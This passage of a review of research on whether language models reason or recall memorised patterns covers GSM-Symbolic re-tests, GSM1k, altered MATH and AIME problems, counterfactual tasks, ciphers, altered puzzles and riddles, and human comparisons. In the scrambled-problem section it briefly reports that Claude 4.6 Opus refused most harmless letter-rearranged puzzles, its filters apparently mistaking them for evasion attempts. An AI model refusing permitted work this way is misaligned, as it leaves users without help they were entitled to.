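Two of those four results may come from a mistake in the original table. It gives Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the variants, 74.6%, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. It also gives both versions of Gemma-7b 25.6% on the variants, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. A later re-test gave less odd results, with Gemma-7b scoring 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, and Llama3-8b scoring 55.0% and 47.4%.

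Ivanova and colleagues also tested seven models jointly, choosing them from different families to avoid counting similar models several times. They found weak evidence of a general fall, and a second set of seven gave slightly weaker evidence. Even if the fall is real, larger numbers could have caused it. In the template that the original paper prints as its example, a child has 62 toys in the GSM8K version and between 100 and 500 in the variants, so the template can't produce the original question. The critics estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%, while Llama3-8b's would hardly change. Phi-3.5-mini's fall across all the templates was 5.9 points, so arithmetic errors could explain much of it if the other templates are similar.

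However, their tests confirmed the GSM-NoOp result. All 25 models did significantly worse when a question included an irrelevant clause. The researchers pointed out that the worked examples' failure to help counts against the original explanation, because a model that matched patterns in its prompt could have copied the right steps.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results on names and numbers aren't significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a pupil who can solve a question should still solve it when the people in it have new names, and a pupil who can't should still fail, so chance should play almost no part. Gemma2-9b, however, failed some renamed versions of questions it had solved. Because it always gave its most probable answer, the new names must have caused these failures. This is good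 evidence of instability but not of brittleness, because renaming alone barely changed average accuracy.

### A re-test of 20 models

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the original questions and their variants on 20 of the 25 models. All 20 have publicly released parameters, and the largest model has 27 billion.

Their analysis starts from the fact that 50 variants of one question aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence. A model that can't handle percentages will fail nearly every variant of a question about percentages. They therefore used a mixed model, a statistical method that separates the difficulty of each template from the effect of being a variant. Statisticians write it like this:

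Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

"Correct" records whether the language model got a question right. "Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. "Id" identifies the template, and the term (1|Id) gives each template its own difficulty. The method estimates an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer on a variant divided by the odds on the original from the same template. If variants make no difference, the ratio is 1. If it is 0.5, a question with odds of 4 to 1 (an 80% chance of a right answer) has variants with odds of 2 to 1 (67%).

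To allow for chance, they drew 100 templates at random from the 100 available, allowing repeats, and repeated the estimate. They did this 2,000 times for each model and counted a fall as significant if fewer than 2.5% of these estimates showed a rise.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant fall. Twenty tests at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average, even if the variants made no difference to any model. After a correction for the number of tests, only Phi-2's fall remained significant.

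| Model | Original | Variants | Significant after allowing for larger numbers? | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | Yes | Weak arithmetic |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | No | None beyond larger numbers |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | No | None beyond larger numbers |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | Yes | Learned patterns |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | No | None beyond larger numbers |
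| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | Yes | Trouble with answer formats |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | No | Losing track of quantities |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | Yes | Learned patterns |

A fall that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and 100 original questions are too few to detect a small one. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average fall across all 20 was about 5 points. These results aren't independent, because many of the models are closely related and all answered the same questions. Even so, the pattern looks more like a small general fall than no fall, which agrees with the earlier critics' weak joint result.

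Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers didn't increase much, but Długosz and colleagues found a clear shift towards larger ones. To measure how demanding the arithmetic was, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a question. For Maya's 6, 12 and 27, this gives 0.78 + 1.08 + 1.43 = 3.29. If every number were ten times as large, each would have one more digit and its logarithm would rise by 1, so the total would be 6.29.

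Adding this measure to the mixed model made the effect of being a variant non-significant for four of the eight models, but did not eliminate it. The odds ratio moved from 0.50 to 0.66 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, and only from 0.50 to 0.58 for Gemma-7b-it. Larger numbers therefore explain part of the fall in these models, but the data are too sparse to say whether they explain all of it.

In the original study, Mirzadeh and colleagues extracted the calculations from Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a question takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic slips could therefore account for about 2 points of the model's total fall, which was 8 points in the original study and 3 in the re-test. They can't explain its score of 42% on questions with two extra clauses. The model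 got 97.1% of calculations right on those questions, and at that rate a question would need about 30 calculations to bring the score down to 42%, so the model must often have chosen the wrong steps.

To look for causes, Długosz and colleagues tested the eight affected models with four other formats for the worked examples. Two formats used ordinary language, and one of these listed the known quantities and the goal before the solution. In the other two, the models had to write a short computer program to do the arithmetic.

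Phi-2's score still fell sharply on the changed questions when it worked in ordinary language, but not when a program did the arithmetic, which suggests that its arithmetic is weak. The scores of Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B fell only with the original layout, and larger numbers didn't explain the fall. The researchers found no better explanation for these two models than patterns learned from the training data, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had proposed as the explanation for all the models. Llama-3-8B's score on the original questions dropped from 55% to 21% and 16% with the two new layouts in ordinary language, and it often gave no answer. It seems to have been unable to follow an unfamiliar layout and solve the problem at the same time.

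The explanation for Gemma-2b is less convincing. Its score no longer fell on the variants when the layout listed the quantities, which could mean that the list helped the model match each number to what it measured. But its score on the originals also dropped, from 19% to 12%, which left little room for a further fall on the variants. The researchers describe all these explanations as hypotheses and say that confirming them would require studying the networks' internals.

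The re-test covered only small models from 2024 and earlier. It included no proprietary models and no questions with irrelevant clauses, so it weakens the evidence about changed names and numbers but doesn't affect the GSM-NoOp result.

### Newly written questions

A template changes the details of a published question but keeps its structure, so new numbers won't reveal whether a model has memorised that structure. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) therefore had people write 1,205 new questions in the style of GSM8K for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, and called the collection GSM1k. In a typical question, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know the selling price that will earn him $24. The researchers, at Scale AI, used no language models to write the questions and initially kept them private.

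The researchers took unusual care to make the new questions as difficult as those in GSM8K. The writers produced 2,108 questions, and the researchers threw out any that a second person solved differently. They also removed questions until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which avoids the main weakness of the GSM-Symbolic templates. People who saw four GSM8K questions and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K questions or 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets.

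The worst models scored 8% lower on GSM1k. Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and the Mistral family did better on the published questions than on the new ones. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. Many of the little-known models chosen from near the top of a public ranking also did substantially worse on the new questions. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no difference.

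Memorisation probably caused part of the gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger gaps, although this accounted for only about a third of the variation between models. The leading models may have avoided a gap because their developers removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve new questions whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

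Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still got more than half the questions right, about as many as a Llama model with over 25 times as many parameters. It had memorised something but also learned some arithmetic reasoning, much like the models that Xie and colleagues trained on knights and knaves puzzles.

GSM1k also helps explain Phi-2's 20-point fall in the re-test of GSM-Symbolic. If memorised questions were the only cause, Phi-2 would be expected to fall by a similar amount on entirely new questions. Its gap on GSM1k, where the answers are no larger than in GSM8K, is smaller, which fits better with the view that larger numbers caused much of the fall. The comparison is rough, because the GSM-Symbolic result is based on 100 original questions and the GSM1k result on more than a thousand.

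### Edits that invalidate the old method

Except for those with more clauses, the variants in GSM-Symbolic keep the original solution method. Huang and colleagues compared edits that keep the method ("simple") with edits that make it fail ("hard"). They chose 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of American high-school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard variant of each problem, changing as little text as possible and making sure that the answer changed.

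In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The chance that the three were sitting next to each other is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must have been sitting next to both of the others. Only two of the six possible orders put the middle person second, so the chance falls to a third of that, 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the variant right in half of 20 attempts. In one wrong attempt, it correctly reasoned that the three must still be sitting together, but answered 1/12. About 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

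| Model | Original | Same method works | Old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The three reasoning models were almost unaffected by edits that left the original method working. An earlier study of MATH with changed numbers found that models lost between 58% and 80% of their accuracy, relative to their original scores. Huang and colleagues found no comparable drop and took this as a sign of progress in newer models. But every model in their study did much worse when the original method no longer worked.

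Part of this second fall in accuracy occurs because the new problems are harder. The students often raised the degree of a polynomial, removed a helpful symmetry or made a number too large for trial and error. The fall doesn't show whether a model wrongly kept to the old method or looked for a new one and didn't find it.

Some of the mistakes suggest that models were relying on the original problem. Some models ignored the changed condition, and some answered the original question, which wasn't in the prompt. A rough estimate from 20 cases found that such mistakes made up 40% of o1-mini's failures. If that share held for the whole test, they would account for about 9 of the 22 points o1-mini lost on the hard variants, and ordinary errors would account for the rest. Adding the original problem and its solution to the prompt sometimes made the results worse, because the model followed the example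 where it no longer applied.

These results concern models from 2024 and early 2025. They suggest that a model can become robust to new numbers well before it reliably avoids familiar methods that no longer work. A test that changes only the numbers will miss this weakness.

### Scrambled competition problems

The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, by researchers in Toronto, tests newer models on changes to the form of the text. It applies 13 alterations to problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Each alteration leaves the mathematics unchanged, and a program can reverse it exactly.

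Some alterations add or replace words. One inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives, and another swaps words for their opposites and lists the swaps. Others change the order of the text. If the word order were reversed, the end of Maya's question would read "left? have she does many How". Some mix two problems by line, word or letter, with an instruction to solve only the first. The last group writes the problem into a grid, for instance down the first column, up the second and down the third. Except for "not not", which needs no explanation, the prompt includes the rule and an instruction to restore the text before solving the problem.

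The average fall was 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models with publicly released parameters did far worse, with falls of 47% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nvidia's Nemotron-7B. Claude 4.6 Opus fell by 52%, but the researchers attribute this to refusals rather than failed reasoning. It declined most prompts that involved rearranged letters, and they suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get round its restrictions. Such refusals are a problem for users with harmless puzzles, but they don't show how well Claude does mathematics.

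It is doubtful that a scrambled problem counts as a close variant, because writing the text into a grid makes the problem harder, while inserting "not not" probably doesn't. The researchers argue that scrambling doesn't change the difficulty because a person with pen, paper and the rule could recover the text. But that person would have to write it out letter by letter before starting the mathematics, and the researchers report no test of how many people would make a mistake.

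The results also suggest that the difficulty lay in decoding the text. All the models did fairly well on the changes to words. Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns, although the mathematics was the same. Language models read text in tokens, chunks that often contain a whole word or several letters, and arranging text in columns breaks up the familiar chunks. Qwen3-30B got no answers right when two problems alternated letter by letter.

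The scoring adds to the difficulty, because an answer counted as wrong if the model reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens, and a model can use all of them deciphering the text before it starts on the mathematics. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on problems written around the edge of a rectangle and solved none of them.

To remove the need for decoding, the researchers gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when they had to solve others first. A network draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention, and the researchers attribute the drop to some attention still going to the earlier working. The final problem is unchanged, so the drop is better evidence of brittleness than failures on a grid, though it shows sensitivity to what comes before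 the question rather than to its wording.

Once a model has restored the text, it has the exact wording of the published problem. If that problem was in its training data, it can recall the solution as easily as it could without the scrambling. The strong scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini therefore show that the best models of early 2026 don't depend on the usual layout of a problem, but they can't rule out memorisation the way scores on new questions can. The benchmark also never changes a premise, so it doesn't test whether those models would take into account that Maya had sold nothing.

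## Familiar tasks with a changed rule, given to models and people

If a tester renames Maya or gives her more candles, a model can still use the method it has learned. But if the tester changes a rule, the usual answer becomes wrong, so a model that recalls it will answer differently from one that works the problem out under the new rule.

Addition in another number base is a simple example. In base 10, a column carries into the next one when its sum reaches 10. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when its sum reaches 9, so "10" means one nine and no ones.

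Suppose a student adds 27 and 35. In base 10, 7 + 5 is twelve, so she writes 2 and carries 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 62. In base 9, twelve is one nine and three ones, so she writes 3 and carries 1, and the answer is 63. The steps are the same, except that she carries at nine instead of ten. If she relies on remembered sums, she will write 62 both times.

Researchers call such versions counterfactual tasks, because they ask for the answer under conditions that differ from the usual ones.

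### Eleven tasks under altered rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, describe a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the question and w is the set of conditions for answering it. In their example, x is "27 + 35" and w is "base 10" or "base 9". An ordinary benchmark changes x and keeps w the same. They changed w in ways that left the general method for solving the problem intact.

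They did this for 11 tasks. For programming, they invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In chess, the knights and bishops swapped starting places, and the model had to decide whether a four-move opening was legal. In the card game SET, a player looks for three cards on which each attribute, such as colour or number, is either all the same or all different. The altered rule required exactly two of the cards to have the same number. Other tasks changed the directions on a map, the tuning of a guitar, the key of a melody or the word order of English.

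A model could fail these tasks because it missed or misread the new rule. To test for this, Wu and colleagues added comprehension checks, which are much easier questions whose answers also depend on the rule. For addition, they asked for the next whole number (in base 9, 30 comes after 28). For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops started.

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 in their versions of early 2023. GPT-4 was generally the strongest, and these are some of its results when the prompt told it to think step by step:

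| Task and altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out a program's result, with lists numbered from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Logic with premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Placing objects on a map turned by 90 degrees | 98.0% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Finding notes of a melody in another key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
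| Chess openings with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| SET with a changed rule for numbers | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4 could usually state the consequences of a new rule in a simple case, but it often didn't apply the rule in a full problem. The contrast was starkest in chess, where GPT-4 always gave the right starting squares but judged openings from those squares hardly better than chance.

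The altered tasks may also be harder. Wu and colleagues point out that sums in base 9 have more digits on average than in base 10, and that a musician may take an extra step to find a note in another key, first recalling it in the usual key and then shifting it. But difficulty doesn't explain why GPT-4 scored higher in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare.

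| Base | No examples | With 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Without examples, GPT-4 did best in base 10 and second best in base 16, though base 16 needs six extra digit symbols and few people would find it easier than base 9. The map task showed a similar pattern. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 71% when north and south were swapped, but to 23% when east and west were. Wu and colleagues suggest that the north-south swap is more familiar because some graphics software measures vertical position downwards from the top of the screen.

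The second column of results is evidence that GPT-4 had more ability than its first scores suggested. Sixteen examples can't contain the answers to a thousand other sums, so the model must already have had most of the procedure. In base 8, its accuracy was 60% when it wrote out its steps without an example, 82% when it answered directly, and 97% when it had seen a single example. A tester who used only the first of these prompts would have judged the model much less capable. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16 even after 16 examples. They conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and that models do some of each.

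They didn't test people, but they suppose that people would do worse than usual under time pressure and could manage the altered tasks given enough time. This is plausible for base 9, but we still don't know how much worse people would do, and so how much of GPT-4's drop in performance counts as brittleness.

### Ciphers and the probability of the answer

Familiarity is also central to the theory in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023). They argue that researchers can predict a system's weaknesses from the problem that shaped it. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that survives on seeds it has buried, does better on tests of spatial memory than a related species that depends less on buried food. Language models were shaped by predicting the next word in internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that a model would be more accurate when the task is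 common, when the text of the right answer is probable, and when the text of the question is probable. They expected this even on tasks with exactly one right answer, where probability should not matter.

One of their tests used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "candle" into "pnaqyr", and a shift of 12 turns it into "omzpxq". Both are equally simple to decode, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the researchers encoded the same sentence with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

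GPT-4 produced a fluent sentence that had little to do with the message, whereas a person who lost her place while decoding would probably produce a few wrong letters or gibberish.

Probability theory suggests how this can happen. For a reader who isn't sure of the decoding,

P(message | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | message) × P(message)

If she decodes perfectly, the first factor on the right is zero for every message except the correct one, so it doesn't matter how likely the message was beforehand. As her decoding becomes less reliable, the answer depends more on what people usually write. Suppose her unreliable decoding fits an odd but correct sentence twice as well as an ordinary but wrong one, and the ordinary sentence is 100 times as common. The ordinary sentence then comes out 50 times as probable.

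The results fitted all three predictions, although the probability of the question mattered less than that of the answer. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were probable sentences and 13% of those that were improbable. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence, and 53% of the time when it wasn't. When it translated English into Pig Latin, a children's word game, it scored 42% with the most common rules and 23% with a rare variant. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which is not a common formula, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

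The models in these tests had learned mainly by predicting text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, the first reasoning model. It did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare tasks. It scored 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 100% on the usual version, which uses the first letter.

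The probability of the answer still affected o1's accuracy, which on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The difference between common and rare tasks also reappeared on harder versions of the tasks. In the original sorting test, the first letters were usually enough to put the words in order. When every word began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. It likewise decoded the less probable messages more accurately with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

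o1 also wrote far more hidden reasoning before answering when the cipher or acronym rule was rare, even where its accuracy was the same. A model can overcome an unfamiliar rule with extra work, and its accuracy on a test that is too easy won't reveal that work. McCoy and colleagues suggest that models could avoid the problem by giving part of the task to a component that doesn't use probabilities, such as one that runs computer code.

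### Letter strings in altered alphabets

Code was central to a dispute over analogies. In one type of puzzle, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people replace the last letter with the one after it and answer i j k m. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 was good at such puzzles, and took this as a sign that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged from its training.

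Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell replied in 2024 with *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave people and GPT models the same kind of puzzle, but with an altered alphabet printed in the question. If m and t swap places, for example, the letter after l is t, so i j k l should change to i j k t. A model that relies on the ordinary alphabet will answer i j k m. Lewis and Mitchell also used comprehension checks like Wu and colleagues', which asked for the next letter in the altered alphabet. People remained about as accurate with the altered alphabets, while the models became less accurate. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' analogical reasoning was less general than people's.

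Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the altered puzzles added a second task. The solver has to keep track of positions in a list to find which letter follows another in a scrambled alphabet, or how far apart two letters are, and language models are bad at counting. A person can run a finger along the printed letters. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it could look up the positions reliably, which removed the difficulty.

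The reply makes one strong argument. GPT-4 could use code to find the letter after l, but to write a useful program it first had to recognise that the puzzle was about replacing the last letter with its successor. Its earlier failures therefore can't all have come from an inability to see the analogy.

The comprehension checks don't refute this, because they required only one letter. A whole puzzle takes several such steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong.

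But Lewis and Mitchell's comparison still holds as a result about behaviour. People applied the relation in an unfamiliar alphabet without a computer, and the models didn't. The two sides disagree mainly about whether keeping track of positions is part of the task or a separate obstacle. It is an obstacle if the aim is to find out whether a model can recognise an analogy, but the reason for the failure hardly matters if the aim is to find out whether the model will answer correctly when the alphabet changes.

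### Puzzles with the difficulty removed

A tester can avoid much of the argument about hidden difficulty by making a familiar problem easier. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles easier while changing as little text as possible. They called the results "unpuzzles".

One original puzzle is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The chameleons can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some thought. When the counts are divided by 3, the remainders are 1, 0 and 2. A meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2. Lowering a number by 1 has the same effect on its remainder as raising it by 2, so all three remainders change in the same way and always differ from one another.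 If every chameleon were the same colour, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder.

In the unpuzzle, there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon, so solving it no longer requires the proof.

The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the easy versions. They often reused steps from the solution to the original, which Malek and colleagues call "reasoning delirium". To test whether the models could do the easy reasoning at all, the researchers rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and two fans who met both switched to the third team. Every model did better on the rewritten versions. Since the logic was the same, the resemblance to a famous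 puzzle must have caused at least some of the failures.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals. On the altered puzzles, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The five smaller models with public parameters scored between 22% and 50%. The title refers to the most distinctive error, in which a model confidently repeats the solution to the original puzzle.

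In one of the originals, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random and walk along the edges. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way around, which happens in two of the eight cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the intended answer is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

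This example is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the altered sentence is odd English. One model's answer included the explicit assumption that the phrase meant the ants pick a direction at random, which is how many people would correct an apparent slip.

Another example is better evidence, although its answer key is also doubtful. In the well-known riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room full of fire, a room full of gunmen and a room full of lions that haven't eaten for three years. The answer is the lions, which will have starved to death. In the altered version, the lions haven't eaten for three days. All three models still chose the lions, explaining that a lion would be dead or harmless after three days without food. That is false, and the old solution very likely influenced the explanation. The intended answer is the room of fire, because the altered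 text puts the fire in a fireplace, but a reader could easily miss that detail.

Flaws like these make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they affect all the models alike. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed, so training to reason seems to help a lot. Prompting the five smaller models to read the puzzle twice and not to use memorised solutions raised their scores by 5 to 10 points. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give no human score, though they write that people do much better on the altered puzzles.

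### Riddles for nine models and 100 people

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, supply the missing comparison and use newer models. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

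Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times. A hundred adults at Princeton University each answered six questions on paper, with no time limit. The researchers accepted any answer that logically resolved the question, even if it wasn't the one they had in mind.

| | Genuine riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
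| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Removing the trick from the questions made them easier for people but harder for the models. Of the models' errors on these altered questions, 90.8% came from treating the question as if it still had a trick. In one of them, someone starts with ten peaches, loses three and has seven left, and the reader has to explain how. The explanation is simple subtraction, though the question resembles a riddle.

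The researchers also have evidence that memory caused the errors. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Models that had memorised a riddle better were more likely to answer it correctly but less likely to answer the altered version correctly. If the altered riddles were simply confusing, memorising the originals wouldn't have made models do worse on them.

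The study didn't test how the models would do after thinking at length, because none of them used an extended reasoning mode and the prompt asked for a definite answer with a one-sentence explanation. Accuracy fell for all nine models, but by widely differing amounts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell least, and it averaged 91% over both kinds of question. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest falls, even though it is an advanced model.

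The comparison with people has another weakness. Fascendini and colleagues discarded answers from people who already knew the riddle. That was sensible for measuring whether people can solve riddles, but it meant comparing people who were mostly reading a riddle for the first time with models that had often memorised it. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle many times might also say "the horse is called Friday" before noticing the word "Monday". She would probably correct herself on rereading the question, but the study didn't test that.

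*The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact about the world were different. All six fell well short of a perfect score, and they did better on scientific and technical topics than on others. The questions aren't altered versions of familiar tasks, so the scores don't measure how much a changed rule lowers accuracy.

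### Altered stories about false beliefs

Psychologists use short stories to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In a typical story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. The child is asked what Sam believes is in the bag, and the correct answer is chocolate. When language models began to pass such tests, some researchers suggested that the models had acquired a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want.

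In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the stories slightly in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one version, the bag was transparent plastic, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag was full of chocolate. Like the models that chose the lions for the condemned man, it gave the answer to the standard story.

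Ullman tested one model on a few stories of his own, without human readers for comparison. Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested more models on larger collections in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, also in 2023. They found some ability to reason about beliefs, but it wasn't robust, and they attributed much of the success to surface cues. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT and Llama models with nearly 2,000 people and found that both people and models scored close to the maximum on standard false-belief stories. A model that had learned how such stories usually end would also score close to the maximum, so this result doesn't settle whether the models can reason about beliefs. Ullman altered the stories for this reason.

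The models in these studies are now several generations old, and newer ones may not fail on the transparent bag. Ullman's example has also been on the internet since 2023, so a new model that gets it right could have been trained on the answer. Testers need newly altered stories for each generation of models.

### Errors that people make too

People also give the usual answer when the question calls for a different one. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble asked primary-school pupils a question along these lines: "There are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship. How old is the captain?" Of 97 pupils, 76 combined the numbers and gave an age. This method usually works, because schoolbook problems nearly always have an answer that pupils can find by combining the numbers. The models that subtracted the small kiwis in GSM-NoOp made a similar mistake, as did the four models that Golsefid tested on questions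 with an impossible premise.

Adults make similar errors in logic. Many people accept arguments such as "all cats are animals, and some animals are pets, so some cats are pets" because they believe the conclusion. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because the pets might all be dogs. Many people also reject valid arguments whose conclusions they think are false. In *Language Models, Like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks*, Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues compared people and language models on three kinds of logical problem. Both people and models were more accurate when a problem's content supported the logical answer than when it conflicted with it.

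Wu and colleagues found the same tendency in an unaltered collection of logic problems. Models were right more often when they judged the premises to be true in the real world, and when the correct label matched their belief about the conclusion. The second result suggests that they sometimes judged the conclusion and ignored the argument. A perfect reasoner's accuracy wouldn't depend on these beliefs, but people aren't perfect reasoners either, so the dependence alone can't show that only models fail to reason.

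Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for the same parallel in everyday situations. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with a choice of two endings. In one scenario, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Nearly everyone chooses "warmer". Changing one word puts the soup on the table, where the stove won't heat it, so "colder" becomes the better answer. Both people and models often got the changed version wrong.

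People were right 92% of the time when the expected change of state followed and 79% of the time when a small edit prevented it. In similar scenarios about actions, their accuracy fell from 88% to 70%. Carelessness doesn't explain all of these errors, because in a second group of 70 people, those who saw a question again tended to repeat their mistake and even defend it.

People averaged 71% overall, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. A much smaller Google model, with 12 billion parameters, scored only 61%, but its pattern of errors was the most like people's, with a correlation of 0.89 between its results and theirs across scenario types. The leading models were more accurate than people but resembled them less. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean more humanlike reasoning, and a model that makes human errors may still reason acceptably by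 human standards.

The right answer is debatable in some of the scenarios. If someone mentions soup and a stove together, a listener may reasonably assume the soup will be heated. Such assumptions help explain the errors, since both people and models seem to fill in the situation that the words usually describe.

General knowledge about soup, pets and school problems misleads people and models in much the same way, but they differ when the error comes from one particular text. The exact wording of a famous riddle misled the models but not most people. The models also did better with a cipher because it was common on the internet, and replaced an improbable message with a more ordinary one. The HANS results fit this division too. People did about equally well whether or not the shared words gave the right answer, while BERT scored close to zero when they didn't.

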